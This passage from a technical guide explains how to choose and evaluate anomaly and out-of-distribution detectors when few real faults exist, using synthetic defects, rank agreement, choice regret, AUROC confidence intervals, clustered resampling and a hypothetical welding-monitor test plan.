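A synthetic test can give the wrong AUROC for every detector and still rank them correctly. In the eye surgery study, for example, synthetic faults made the trained classifier look much better than it was, but MahaAD did as well as any other detector on the synthetic scans and was the best on the real ones. A synthetic test may therefore be enough for choosing a detector, even if it can't show how many real faults that detector will catch.

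Rank agreement measures how far two tests put the detectors in the same order. A common version, Kendall's τ, looks at every pair of detectors:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Choice regret measures what a wrong choice costs. Pröll, Kraxner and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Anomaly Synthesis for Model Selection Under Data Scarcity*, define it as

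choice regret = f(c*) − f(ĉ)

where f is performance on real data, c* is the best candidate and ĉ is the one that the test picked. Suppose an engineer has three detectors and two synthetic tests, with these AUROCs:

| Detector | Real faults | Synthetic test 1 | Synthetic test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Test 1 overstates every AUROC by at least 0.13 but ranks the detectors correctly, so its τ is 1 and its regret is 0. Test 2 has errors of at most 0.09, but it ranks C, the worst detector, first. Its τ is −0.33 and its regret is 0.13.

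Two tests with the same τ can have different regrets. A test that swapped only B and C would have a τ of 0.33 and a regret of zero, because the engineer would still pick A. Swapping only A and B gives the same τ but a regret of 0.04. Regret is closer to what an engineer cares about, although a low regret doesn't mean that the chosen detector is good. If all the candidates have real AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.55, even the worst choice has a regret of at most 0.02. It therefore helps to compare the regret with that of a simple rule, such as always using the largest network.

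### Ten networks and 329 tasks

Fung, Qiu and colleagues tested this idea on photographs in *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (2023). Their method, SWSA, needs as few as ten normal images. It uses a diffusion model pretrained on ImageNet to blend pairs of them, giving one image's internal features a weight of 0.7 and the other's 0.3. The blends usually have realistic backgrounds and textures but a distorted subject. Ten images of each kind make 100 synthetic anomalies. SWSA then mixes the anomalies with other normal images and picks the candidate detector with the highest AUROC. Fung and colleagues also made anomalies with CutPaste, which cuts a patch from an image and pastes it elsewhere.

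The candidates were ten pretrained networks, five ResNets and five Vision Transformers. In each of the 329 tasks, the normal class was one of 200 bird species, one of 102 flower species, or one of 27 products from two industrial benchmarks, MVTec AD (15) and VisA (12). The real anomalies were the other species or defective products. Fung and colleagues measured each network's AUROC against all of a task's anomalies together and against the hardest type alone. The regrets below are differences between the average AUROCs they report.

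| Images | Anomalies | Best network picked, diffusion | Best network picked, CutPaste | Regret, diffusion | Regret, CutPaste | Regret, largest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | all | 109 of 200 | 62 of 200 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| Birds | hardest | 66 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 0.089 | 0.083 | 0.173 |
| Flowers | all | 62 of 102 | 37 of 102 | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.003 |
| Flowers | hardest | 59 of 102 | 37 of 102 | 0.023 | 0.045 | 0.034 |
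| MVTec AD | all | 2 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 0.051 | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| MVTec AD | hardest | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 0.115 | 0.107 | 0.069 |
| VisA | all | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0.060 | 0.052 | 0.059 |
| VisA | hardest | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0.109 | 0.078 | 0.116 |

The diffusion images worked well for birds and flowers. For each, τ between the synthetic ranking and the real ranking on all anomalies together was 0.87, so 42 of the 45 pairs of networks were in the same order in the two rankings. The correlation stayed above 0.8 when Fung and colleagues kept only the five hardest synthetic images per task.

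On the industrial products, choosing a network by its results on synthetic anomalies was little better than choosing at random. In 54 tests, covering 27 products in two settings, each kind of synthetic anomaly led to the best of the ten networks six times, while random choice would average 5.4. On MVTec AD, always taking the largest network would have worked better than using the synthetic test.

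These results are hard to reconcile with the study's main claims. In an early version, Fung and colleagues wrote that their method selected the true best model in five of six cases, whereas Pröll and colleagues describe its selection accuracy on industrial data as low. The early figure probably counts each combination of dataset and setting as one case and compares the networks' average AUROCs over all the tasks in that combination. Averaging over 15 products removes much of the noise, but a factory that makes one product has only one task and can't average this way.

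The 2024 revision compares synthetic anomalies with other ways of choosing a network, such as taking the largest. It claims only that synthetic anomalies found the best network most often, and led to the highest AUROC, in six of eight settings. On VisA, finding the best network for one product in twelve was enough to tie for the highest rate. The relevant figure for a factory is the count of successful picks per task, which supports Pröll and colleagues.

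Fung and colleagues attribute the industrial failures to the defects themselves. In the features of one of the networks, images with real defects overlapped with normal images, while images of other bird and flower species lay further away, and so did the diffusion images. They also looked for a mathematical guarantee that the synthetic test would preserve the ranking. The difference between the synthetic and real test sets limits how much the comparison between two models can change, but the sets differed too much for this bound to be useful.

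They used the same method to choose the wording of text prompts for CLIP, which can detect defects by checking whether an image matches "a photo of a transistor" better than "a photo of a transistor with defect". With ten templates available, choosing prompts with diffusion images gave an average AUROC of 0.967 on flowers, compared with 0.962 for averaging all ten prompts. On MVTec AD, the chosen prompts did worse than the average of all ten, at 0.728 compared with 0.753.

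### Defects at four severities

Pröll and colleagues had more success on MVTec AD. They give a language model the name of a product and up to ten defect-free photographs. The model searches the literature for how such products get damaged, selects three to five kinds of damage, and describes how each looks, using at least two independent sources. It then writes instructions for an image-editing model to add each kind of damage at four levels of severity. The literature rarely describes early damage, so the language model produces the two milder levels by softening its descriptions of the two severe ones.

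Image editors tend to alter the whole picture slightly, which a detector could pick up. The method therefore compares the features of the original and edited images region by region. It keeps the edit only where the change is more than four standard deviations above the average change in the background, and restores the original everywhere else. It also adds noise to the edited region to match the camera's noise. A separate model then scores how well each edit follows its instruction, and the method discards the poor ones, which made up 10% to 20% of the images.

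The candidates were versions of PatchCore, which stores features of small patches from normal images and scores a new image by how far its patches are from the stored ones. Pröll and colleagues varied the network that computes the features, the layers they come from, the image resolution and other settings. They gave each version one, two, four or eight normal images, and ran every experiment with three random seeds. The table shows the average regret in AUROC on real defects for each of the 15 products.

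| Defects used to choose | Mean regret | Median regret | Regret on worst product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| Second level | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.084 |
| Third level | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.069 |
| Most severe | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.095 |
| All four levels | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.050 |
| None (best fixed version) | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.105 |

The last row is a demanding comparison because Pröll and colleagues used the real test data to find the single version that did best across all products. An engineer without real defects could not do this and would probably choose a worse one. The synthetic test did not use the real test data, and with the mildest defects it still cut the regret by 45%.

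The differences between severities are less certain. Regret does not rise steadily with severity, since the second level did as badly as the fourth. With 15 products, a change of 0.05 on one product moves the mean by 0.003, so a few products could account for much of the mildest level's lead. The mildest defects also have the least support in the literature, because the language model had to extrapolate them.

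Using all four levels together was almost as good as using the mildest alone. This makes sense if every candidate detects the severe defects easily, because those defects then raise every candidate's average by about the same amount and the mild ones still determine the ranking. A tester who is unsure which severity to use can include several, as long as some are hard to detect.

### Why obvious faults cannot rank detectors

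Suppose OOD scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one, and detector B always separates faults from normal inputs by 20% more than detector A. A tester has 60 faulty images and 40 normal ones, which make 2,400 pairs of one faulty and one normal image. The table shows how many pairs each detector would put in the wrong order on average.

| Separation, A and B | AUROC, A | AUROC, B | Wrong pairs, A | Wrong pairs, B |
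|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.12 | 0.528 | 0.534 | 1,132 | 1,119 |
| 1 and 1.2 | 0.760 | 0.802 | 575 | 475 |
| 3 and 3.6 | 0.983 | 0.995 | 41 | 13 |
| 6 and 7.2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.03 | 0.0004 |

B is better in every row, but in the last row both detectors will almost always get every pair right. The test then ends in a tie, and the engineer has to choose at random. Actual detectors often score slightly below 1 on obvious faults, perhaps 0.9996 and 0.9992, which seems to rank them. But with 2,400 pairs, those scores differ by only one pair, and a speck of dust in one normal image could reverse the order.

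When Fung and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet photographs as the anomalies, nearly every network had an AUROC of about 1.0, and the rank correlation with the real results was close to zero. The random points that Lau and colleagues used as synthetic anomalies have the same weakness, since a perfect average precision on them cannot show which version of a classifier would do better on unknown attacks.

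Faults can also be too mild to separate the detectors. In the first row of the table, both detectors are close to guessing, and B's expected advantage is 13 pairs out of 2,400, which chance variation would easily hide. The softened instruction may also produce products that an inspector would accept, and a detector is right not to flag those.

The calculation assumes that B is better at every severity, but the ranking of detectors can change between subtle and gross faults. If most real faults in a system are gross ones, such as disconnected cables, a test with only subtle faults could favour the wrong detector. The engineer should therefore test on gross faults first, and use subtle ones to choose among the detectors that pass.

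### How realistic the defects have to be

Pröll and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other sources of synthetic defects. MIRAGE also uses an image generator with prompts from a model that can interpret images, but it does not grade severity or restore the unedited regions. DRAEM makes simpler, hand-crafted local changes. This experiment used fewer PatchCore versions and 60 synthetic defect images, so its regrets cannot be compared with those above.

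| Product | Best fixed version | Pröll and colleagues' images | MIRAGE | DRAEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazelnut | 0.078 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.066 |
| Pill | 0.039 | 0.000 | 0.029 | 0.081 |
| Toothbrush | 0.057 | 0.032 | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| Grid | 0.036 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| Mean of all 15 | 0.038 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.027 |

On average, the generated images led to much better choices of detector than DRAEM's images did. DRAEM's were good enough for the metal grid, but for pills they led to worse choices than using no test at all. The first two generators nearly tied, which suggests that restoring the background and grading the severity added little here. These steps may matter more for detectors that are sensitive to traces left by the editor.

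Crude images may not be the only reason SWSA failed on the same benchmark, because DRAEM's images are also crude and selecting with them still beat the fixed version on average. SWSA's candidates were also weaker. Even the best network for each product in Fung and colleagues' tests had an average AUROC of only 0.757 on MVTec AD, while the best PatchCore version reached 0.964. When networks barely detect defects, their ranking may depend on quirks of the particular product, which no synthetic test could predict. Settling this would require testing both kinds of image on both sets of candidates.

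Selection failed when the task was to locate the defects instead of flagging the image. Pröll and colleagues measured how well each detector's map of abnormal areas overlapped the true defects. The chosen versions averaged 0.866, slightly below the best fixed version at 0.877 and well below the best possible choice at 0.935, probably because the edited regions were larger and more continuous than real defects. A synthetic test can therefore be good enough for choosing a detector that flags defective images but not for choosing one that locates the defects.

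### A turbine without a single known defect

Pröll and colleagues then applied the method to a Pelton turbine, a wheel turned by water jets that strike its buckets. Sediment, cavitation and stones gradually damage the buckets. They needed the method here because none of their 190 photographs from one turbine showed a defect, and damaging a wheel on purpose would have been too expensive. They generated 320 defective images, covering four kinds of damage at four severities, and another 320 edited images without defects.

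The four detectors had an average AUROC of 0.980. It ranged from 0.998 for the most severe damage to 0.948 for the mildest, and fell to 0.867 for mild cavitation. Editing alone had little effect on the detectors, since their AUROC for distinguishing edited but undamaged images from real ones was 0.583.

No one can yet calculate a gap or a regret for this turbine, because both require real defects. The figure of 0.980 also weights each severity equally, but a camera monitoring a wheel as it wears will record mild damage first. If the generated damage looks like real damage, the results for mild damage are therefore a better guide to how early the system would raise an alarm. Pröll and colleagues suggest supervising the system at first, which would also let them collect real defects as they appear.

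### Tuning one setting of a detector

A tester can also use synthetic inputs to set a parameter of a single detector, such as N in the LogitGap score. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) defines this score as the largest logit minus the average of the next N − 1. For ID inputs, one logit usually stands well above the rest, so a small gap suggests an OOD input. If the logits are 9, 5, 4, 0 and 0, the gap is 4.5 with N = 3 and 6.75 with N = 5. A large N includes many irrelevant classes, while a very small N discards useful information.

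To choose N, Liang and colleagues take the features of 100 ID images and mix pairs from different classes, adding 0.3 of one to 0.7 of the other. For classifiers with many classes, they also add Gaussian noise. They pick the N for which the average of the second through N-th logits differs most between these mixtures and the ID images. For a CLIP classifier with the 1,000 ImageNet classes, this gave N = 88. Using real OOD images instead gave 90, 100 or 110, depending on the test set. The table shows miss rates at 95% acceptance.

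| OOD images | Fixed rule, N = 200 | N from synthetic features | N from real OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 76.83% | 77.42% | 77.22% |
| ImageNet-O | 72.35% | 71.95% | 71.60% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 76.37% | 75.40% | 75.39% |

Tuning N on synthetic features instead of real OOD images raised the miss rate by at most 0.35 percentage points, but N was easy to choose, since the miss rate on each of these sets varies by little more than two points for N between about 100 and 400. With only a few logits, the miss rate exceeds 80% on all three sets, and with nearly all 1,000 it reaches 81% on ImageNet-OOD. On NINCO, setting N to a fifth of the number of classes beat both tuned values. Tuning helped more on far OOD images, where the average miss rate fell from 43.4% to 41.1%.

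The recipe also has its own settings. Liang and colleagues weight the noise by 0.8 when there are 100 or 1,000 classes and leave it out when there are 10 or 20. An engineer with a different kind of data would have to choose that weight instead of N.

### Injected anomalies in time series

For sensor data, engineers often choose the model that reconstructs or forecasts normal data most accurately. *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025), which concerns sounds inside electric vehicles, points out that this criterion does not measure the error on faulty data. A model that reconstructs everything accurately, including faults, would be chosen even though it could not detect them. The alternative is to add synthetic anomalies to the validation data.

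Goswami, Challu and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Time-series Anomaly Detection*, compared these approaches using 19 detectors and ten datasets, including heart signals, breathing and server loads. They injected nine types of anomaly, one at a time, into copies of the recordings: spikes, reversed stretches, changes of speed, noise, cutoffs to a constant level, smoothing, rescaling, a drifting baseline and a linear distortion. For each type, they chose the detector with the best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). They also tried choosing the detector whose ranking of time points most resembled those of other detectors.

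The table shows the number of datasets, out of ten, on which each method was significantly better or worse than another way of choosing a detector. The last two columns compare each method with choosing a detector using labels for a fifth of the recordings and with always choosing the best detector.

| Basis for the choice | Better than random | Worse than random | Worse than labels | Worse than the best detector |
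|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected rescaling | 8 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Injected noise | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Injected spikes | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Mean squared prediction error | 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Similarity to the nearest other detector | 0 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Labels on a fifth of recordings | 4 | 0 | – | 7 |

Choosing a detector with the best injected anomalies worked about as well as choosing one with labels for a fifth of the recordings, which would take an expert many hours to produce. That makes the anomalies useful, but the labels are not a high standard, because on seven datasets the detector chosen with them was worse than the best one. Choosing by similarity between detectors failed badly, probably because poor detectors tend to make the same mistakes.

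No type of injected anomaly was best on every dataset, and knowing the likely faults helped. Changes of speed and cutoffs worked well for breathing, where slowing is a common sign of sleep apnoea. Noise worked well for air temperature, perhaps because those recordings contain noise that imitates a failing sensor. The result is somewhat weakened because the archive that supplied nine of the ten datasets contains some synthetic anomalies, and its creators added noise or distortion to 100 of its 250 recordings. Injected noise may therefore have predicted performance on anomalies that were partly synthetic.

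An engineer who doesn't know which type to trust could combine them. Goswami and colleagues gave each detector points for its rank on each test and added up the points. They proved that this vote becomes more reliable as tests are added, provided the tests err independently and each ranks any two detectors correctly more than half the time. In practice, the simple vote was worse than the best detector on nine datasets. Using the votes only to find the one test that agreed best with the others worked better, and was worse than the best detector on six. Goswami and colleagues had narrowed the vote to five types of injected anomaly after seeing real labels, so an engineer with no labels has to assume that those five are also good choices for other data.

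More recent work is cautious about this approach. *RAMSeS* (2026) objects that Goswami and colleagues' method assumes injected anomalies resemble real ones. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) judges that existing ways of selecting detectors without labels provide limited benefit, and proposes choosing detectors by their performance on other labelled datasets with the same type of anomaly and data. *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* (July 2026) still calls the problem open, citing a failed attempt to choose sound detectors with a substitute validation set.

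Even when a synthetic test picks the right detector, that detector's score is likely to be too high. Suppose that ten detectors all have a true AUROC of 0.90 on the synthetic faults, and that each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.02. The highest of the ten measured scores will average about 0.93. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) found this pattern in detectors chosen by validation AUROC, whose scores frequently fell on the test data. An engineer who wants to report a score for the chosen detector should measure it again on a fresh set of synthetic faults.

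## What a small set of real abnormal inputs can establish

A fresh set of synthetic faults corrects for luck in choosing a detector, but it can't show how the detector handles real faults. Many engineers eventually collect a few real faults, perhaps twenty recordings from a maintenance log or a few hundred from a dedicated study. Twenty are enough to show that a synthetic test is badly misleading, but too few to confirm that it is reliable.

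### The standard error of an AUROC

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of an AUROC, A, measured on n_out OOD inputs and n_in ID inputs:

SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (n_out − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_in − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_out · n_in) }

Q₁ is the probability that two random OOD inputs both score higher than one random ID input. Q₂ is the probability that one random OOD input scores higher than two random ID inputs. An engineer can estimate both directly from the data or use the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A), which Hanley and McNeil found to work well for several shapes of score distribution.

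At an AUROC of 0.90, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853. With 20 OOD and 1,000 ID inputs, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.09, 0.16 and 42.6. Dividing their sum by 20,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.046, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.81 to 0.99. With 258 inputs of each kind, as in the eye surgery study, the standard error is 0.014 and the interval runs from 0.87 to 0.93.

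Almost all of the error in the smaller test comes from the OOD inputs. With a million ID inputs, the error would still be 0.046, and with only 20 ID inputs, it would rise only to 0.051. To halve the error, the engineer has to collect four times as many faults.

The symmetric interval also misses the true value too often when the AUROC is near 1. *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve* (Kottas, Kuss and Zapf, 2014) reports simulated tests with 20 cases, 20 controls and a true AUROC of about 0.9. Three common 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 90% of the time. An interval computed on the logit scale, log(A/(1 − A)), and converted back did much better. For the 20 faults above, this interval runs from 0.77 to 0.96.

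Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.98 on synthetic faults and 0.70 on 20 real ones. The standard error at 0.70 is about 0.066, so the gap is more than four standard errors, and the synthetic test clearly overestimated performance on real faults. If the AUROC on the 20 real faults were 0.90 instead, the gap would be less than two standard errors and could be due to chance.

Choosing between detectors on real faults takes even more data. Hanley and McNeil calculated that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.90 requires 350 normal and 350 abnormal cases for each detector, if the detectors are scored on separate cases. Scoring both on the same inputs makes the comparison much more precise, because an unusually hard fault lowers both AUROCs. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.046 and their correlation is 0.8, the standard error of their difference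 is 0.029, compared with 0.065 if they were uncorrelated.

### Catching twenty faults out of twenty

If a detector ranks all 20 faults above every ID input, its AUROC is 1 and Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the detector's true performance is still uncertain. The miss rate at a fixed threshold shows how large that uncertainty is. A detector with a true miss rate m catches 20 independent faults in a row with probability (1 − m)²⁰. This is 5% when m is 13.9%, so catching all 20 rules out miss rates above about 14% with 95% confidence.

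The table gives this upper limit for other numbers of faults, along with the standard error of an AUROC of 0.90 measured against 1,000 ID inputs.

| Real faults | Standard error of AUROC | Upper limit on miss rate, none missed | Upper limit, one missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.092 | 45% | 66% |
| 20 | 0.046 | 14% | 22% |
| 59 | 0.027 | 5% | 8% |
| 258 | 0.013 | 1.2% | 1.8% |

The liver detector described earlier caught all five failures among the outside scans, but with only five cases, it could still miss almost half of such failures in the long run.

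### A thousand copies of twenty recordings

Perturbed copies of a recording share its patient, device and underlying fault, so a detector that misses one copy will probably miss most of the others. If an engineer makes 50 copies of each of 20 real recordings and the detector catches all 1,000, the formula above seems to put the miss rate below 0.3%. But a detector that misses every copy of 10% of recordings and none of the rest has a 12% chance of catching all 1,000 copies, the same as its chance of catching all 20 originals. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the general point that clustering raises the probability of seeing no failures.

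A standard approximation for the number of independent inputs that n clustered ones are worth is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is now the number of inputs per cluster and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, apply it to 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people. With a correlation of 0.6, the segments are worth about 48 independent ones. For 50 copies of each of 20 recordings, the effective number is 169 if ρ is 0.1, 39 if it is 0.5 and 22 if it is 0.9.

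For a miss rate, the correlation ρ has to measure whether copies fall on the same side of the threshold. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) shows that this correlation can differ greatly from the correlation between the scores, and that it changes with the threshold. In one collection of documents, the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent rows for estimating the median score and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile.

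Resampling whole recordings avoids having to estimate ρ:

1. Draw 20 recordings at random from the 20, with replacement, and include all the copies of each one drawn.
2. Resample the ID data in the same way, by patient or device. If a patient supplied both ID and OOD recordings, draw them together.
3. Compute the AUROC, repeat the process a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

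*Within-Cluster Resampling Methods for Clustered Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Data* proposes a variant that draws one observation per patient in each resample and averages the results, so a patient with many recordings counts no more than one with few. Resampling doesn't help when the score is perfect, because every resample is also perfect, so the engineer then has to use the limit for 20 independent faults.

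The unit to resample should be whatever will be new when the detector is used. If the detector will run on new devices and the 20 recordings came from three devices, the test has three independent units for that purpose, however many patients it covers. Baygin and colleagues warn against splitting copies of one source between training and testing, because the model will then have already seen a version of each test input.

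The copies can be used to measure how much noise can be added to each of these 20 recordings before the detector's result changes. This measurement requires many copies, and its results apply only to these 20 recordings.

### Rotating the abnormal classes

With so few real faults, an engineer may want to use each one for both tuning and testing, in different rounds. Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025), in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, propose a form of cross-validation for this. They divide the ID data into, say, five parts with the same mix of classes in each. They divide the OOD data by class, keeping all the inputs of a class in the same part. The detector trains on four parts and is tested on the fifth, and this repeats until every part has been used for testing. Because the OOD data is split by class, a detector that learns from OOD examples is never tested on OOD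 classes it trained on.

A test of the cross-validation method compared eight detectors on 11 pairs of image datasets. The reference was the average of results from 100 random splits of the same data. The cross-validation was then run ten times to check whether it found the same statistically significant differences between detectors. When the reference showed a difference in AUROC, the cross-validation also found it in an average of 9.2 of the ten runs. When the reference showed no difference, the cross-validation reported one in an average of 0.9 runs. For the share of OOD images caught at a 5% false-alarm rate, the corresponding figures were 9.8 and 2.0.

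The comparison shows that a few rounds of cross-validation can replace a hundred random splits. The reference used the same images, so the comparison doesn't establish that either method predicts performance on faults from outside those datasets.

Dividing the data by class may also let the network learn a shortcut. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the detector fDBD caught 18% of Tiny ImageNet images with 5% false alarms. After training on other Tiny ImageNet classes, it caught 100%. When the ID and OOD classes both came from CIFAR-100, the same kind of training raised detection only from 28% to 32%. The network had probably learned to recognize the look of Tiny ImageNet images, regardless of what they show. An engineer whose real faults all came from one machine should therefore separate the data by machine as well as by fault type.

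### What ID data can and cannot fix

*Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (Hahn, Voets and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads an arc welder's current and voltage and predicts whether the weld is satisfactory. Suppose a factory uses such a system on 2,000 welds a day, one in 500 of which is abnormal, and accepts false alarms on 1% of normal welds.

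The engineer can set this threshold without any examples of faults. She sorts the scores of n normal welds that the detector didn't train on and uses the k-th lowest as the threshold, where k is 0.99(n + 1) rounded up. With 1,000 welds, the threshold is the 991st lowest score. If the welds are independent, the share of future normal welds below the threshold follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, as Noonan explains. The false alarm rate will average 1% across samples, but a particular sample of 1,000 could easily give a rate from 0.5% to 1.7%, or 10 to 34 false alarms a day. With 5,000 welds, the range narrows to 15 to 26 a day.

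She should compute one score per weld because the monitor can raise only one alarm per weld. If it scored 100 segments of each weld, with independent false alarms on 1% of segments, 63% of normal welds would trigger at least one false alarm.

None of this determines how many faults the detector catches. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) reports that thresholds set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs also accept 60% to 96% of out-of-distribution inputs in the OpenOOD benchmark.

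Some researchers use the model's mistakes on ID data as substitutes for OOD inputs. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) found that thresholds chosen this way usually worked acceptably on images, but less well than thresholds chosen with real OOD data. Hahn and colleagues also do this, picking the threshold that maximizes Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Misjudged normal welds are real data, but a disconnected cable may not score like them.

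Synthetic faults can suggest a detection rate for each threshold. Multiplying the rates by the number of normal and abnormal welds then gives the daily totals:

false alarms = N(1 − π) · FPR

misses = N · π · (1 − TPR)

where N is the number of welds a day and π is the share that are abnormal. Suppose the detector catches 98%, 95% and 80% of synthetic faults at three thresholds. The last column shows what happens if it catches ten percentage points fewer of the real ones.

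| Normal welds accepted | False alarms a day | Misses a day, synthetic rate | Misses a day, ten points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| 99% | 20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

Moving the threshold from 99.9% to 99% adds 18 inspections a day and reduces misses by 0.6 a day, or 30 inspections for each extra fault caught. Moving it from 99% to 95% takes about 670 inspections per extra fault. The factory can compare these numbers with the cost of a failed weld. Maximizing Youden's J would select the 99% threshold at any prevalence. If only one weld in 50,000 were abnormal, that choice would require 3,000 extra inspections per extra fault caught.

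A change in the normal data can change both the false alarm rate and the detection rate. Suppose OOD scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one, and a new power supply with a smoother signal lowers every score by 0.5. At the 99% threshold, detection falls from 95% to 87%, and misses rise from 0.2 a day to 0.5. False alarms also fall, from 20 a day to about 5, so the detector would seem to have improved if only false alarms were tracked.

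Even a different mix of familiar work can change the false alarm rate. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) shows that a single threshold can produce very different false alarm rates across ID classes. If the rate is 0.5% on thin plates and 3% on thick ones, a factory with 80% thin plates has an overall rate of 1%. If it switches to 80% thick plates, the rate rises to 2.5%, or 50 false alarms a day. When the engineer resets the threshold on recent normal welds, she should also rebuild the synthetic faults from those welds.

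### A test plan for the welding monitor

Hahn and colleagues trained their system on overlap joints, where one sheet lies on top of another, and kept all the T-joints for testing. The factory could extend this approach with four layers of tests. The faults and results below are hypothetical.

| Layer | Test inputs | Decision | What the tester may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations | disconnected voltage lead, doubled current reading, swapped channels | reject or repair a detector that accepts more than 10% of any type | it flags these faults at these strengths |
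| Mild synthetic faults | slow voltage drift, brief dropouts, slight timing errors | choose the detector with the highest AUROC | it did best of the candidates on these faults |
| Held-out groups | T-joints, one plate thickness, one type of wire | report each group and investigate the worst | it catches this share of each group on this equipment |
| Sealed real faults | 20 separate incidents from the factory | accept or reject the finished system | its miss rate on such incidents is below a stated limit |

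The engineer applies each simulated fault to the raw signals of 100 normal welds from different batches. If the detector flags all 100 welds with a disconnected lead, she can claim only that it misses fewer than 3% of disconnections simulated this way.

The engineer uses the mild synthetic faults only to choose among the detectors that pass. She has too few real faults to identify the best detector, so she can't compute the choice regret, which is the real performance lost by choosing the wrong one. If the winner has an AUROC of 0.88 on the synthetic faults and the runner-up has 0.84, she records the order and the margin, then checks the winner on types of fault she kept out of the comparison. She doesn't report 0.88 as the winner's performance in the factory.

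T-joints are a good near-OOD group because their current and voltage differ only subtly from those of overlap joints. Hahn and colleagues have 104,531 T-joint cycles, but these come from far fewer welding runs, so the engineer should use the number of runs rather than cycles as the sample size when she computes the uncertainty. She should also score overlap joints from the same sessions as a control.

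Someone outside the development team keeps the 20 real incidents until the detector and its threshold are final. If the detector then catches 19, the measured miss rate is 5%, and the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 22% for the kinds of fault that staff notice and record. With four abnormal welds a day, that means about 0.2 misses a day and probably no more than 0.9. This result agrees with the 95% detection rate on synthetic faults, but it would also be unsurprising if the true detection rate were 85%. If the detector caught only 12, the true miss rate would almost certainly be above 20%, and the synthetic estimate would be wrong.

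After a bad result, the engineer may want to fix the detector and retest it on the same 20 incidents. Baygin and colleagues treat any test set that has influenced a decision as development data, so she would need new incidents to make the same claim about the repaired version.

Collecting real abnormal inputs takes time. Alarms reveal only the faults that the detector caught, so staff also have to check welds that it passed. In Hahn and colleagues' system, judging a weld's quality means cutting it open. At 0.2 misses a day, inspecting 100 randomly chosen passed welds every day would find one missed fault about every 100 days. Vishwakarma and colleagues propose asking experts to label selected inputs while the detector is in use and adjusting the threshold based on those labels, which makes better use of each inspection. The factory should still choose some welds at random, because inspectors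 would otherwise never see faults with very low scores.
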